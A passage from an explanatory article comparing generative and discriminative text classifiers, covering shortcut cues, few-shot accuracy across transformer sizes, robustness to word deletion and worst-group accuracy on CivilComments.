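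This explanation predicts that the generative model would do better if the style affected only one word per review. An experiment could test this by limiting the Gen Z slang to a single "ngl" at the start while keeping the correlation at 90%. It would also show whether the result depends on generative training in general or on how well GPT-2 models repeated cues.

### Classification with few examples

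Generative text classifiers have a better record when there are few labeled examples. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues found that generative LSTMs, an older type of language network, were more accurate than discriminative ones on small training sets. These models also generally beat simpler generative models such as naive Bayes. As *Generative or Discriminative?* recounts, the generative LSTMs put the label before the text and included the class prior.

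That study used a single model size. *Generative or Discriminative?*, an earlier paper from much the same team as the shortcut experiments, made the same comparison with transformers of three sizes. The researchers trained five types of classifier from scratch on nine datasets, including news topics, film reviews and offensive posts. They varied the amount of training data from 128 examples to the full training set and used three random seeds, for 2,835 runs in total.

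The result depended on model size. With one layer, every model performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the discriminative encoder improved with more data. With 12 layers, the label-first generative model did better than the encoder on small training sets, but its lead shrank as the data grew. The pseudo-generative masked model was the best 12-layer model on large training sets.

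A text diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden words, also did well with little data and was the best of the six-layer models. The researchers call it generative, but it classifies by filling in a hidden label, so it is closer to a pseudo-generative classifier than to one that compares p(x|y) across classes.

The label-last model was generally less accurate than the label-first model on small training sets, and its results varied more between runs. It was more accurate on large training sets. This agrees with both CivilComments studies, where the label-last model had higher average accuracy after training on the full dataset.

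These experiments drew their test data from the same distribution as the training data, so they measure how quickly a classifier learns, not whether it avoids shortcuts. In one test, however, the researchers removed random words from the text until a model's weighted F1 had fallen by 10%. The 12-layer generative model reached that point after losing 37.8% of the words, while the encoder tolerated losing 51.1% and the diffusion model 54.4%. The masked model reached it at only 34.4%, so learning to fill in hidden words was not enough to provide this tolerance.

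A generative classifier's advantage with few training examples does not necessarily extend to minority groups. A random sample of 128 comments from CivilComments would contain only about 15 toxic ones, of which probably one or two would mention Black people. On the restyled movie reviews, Kasa and colleagues found that the generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every training-set size they tried.
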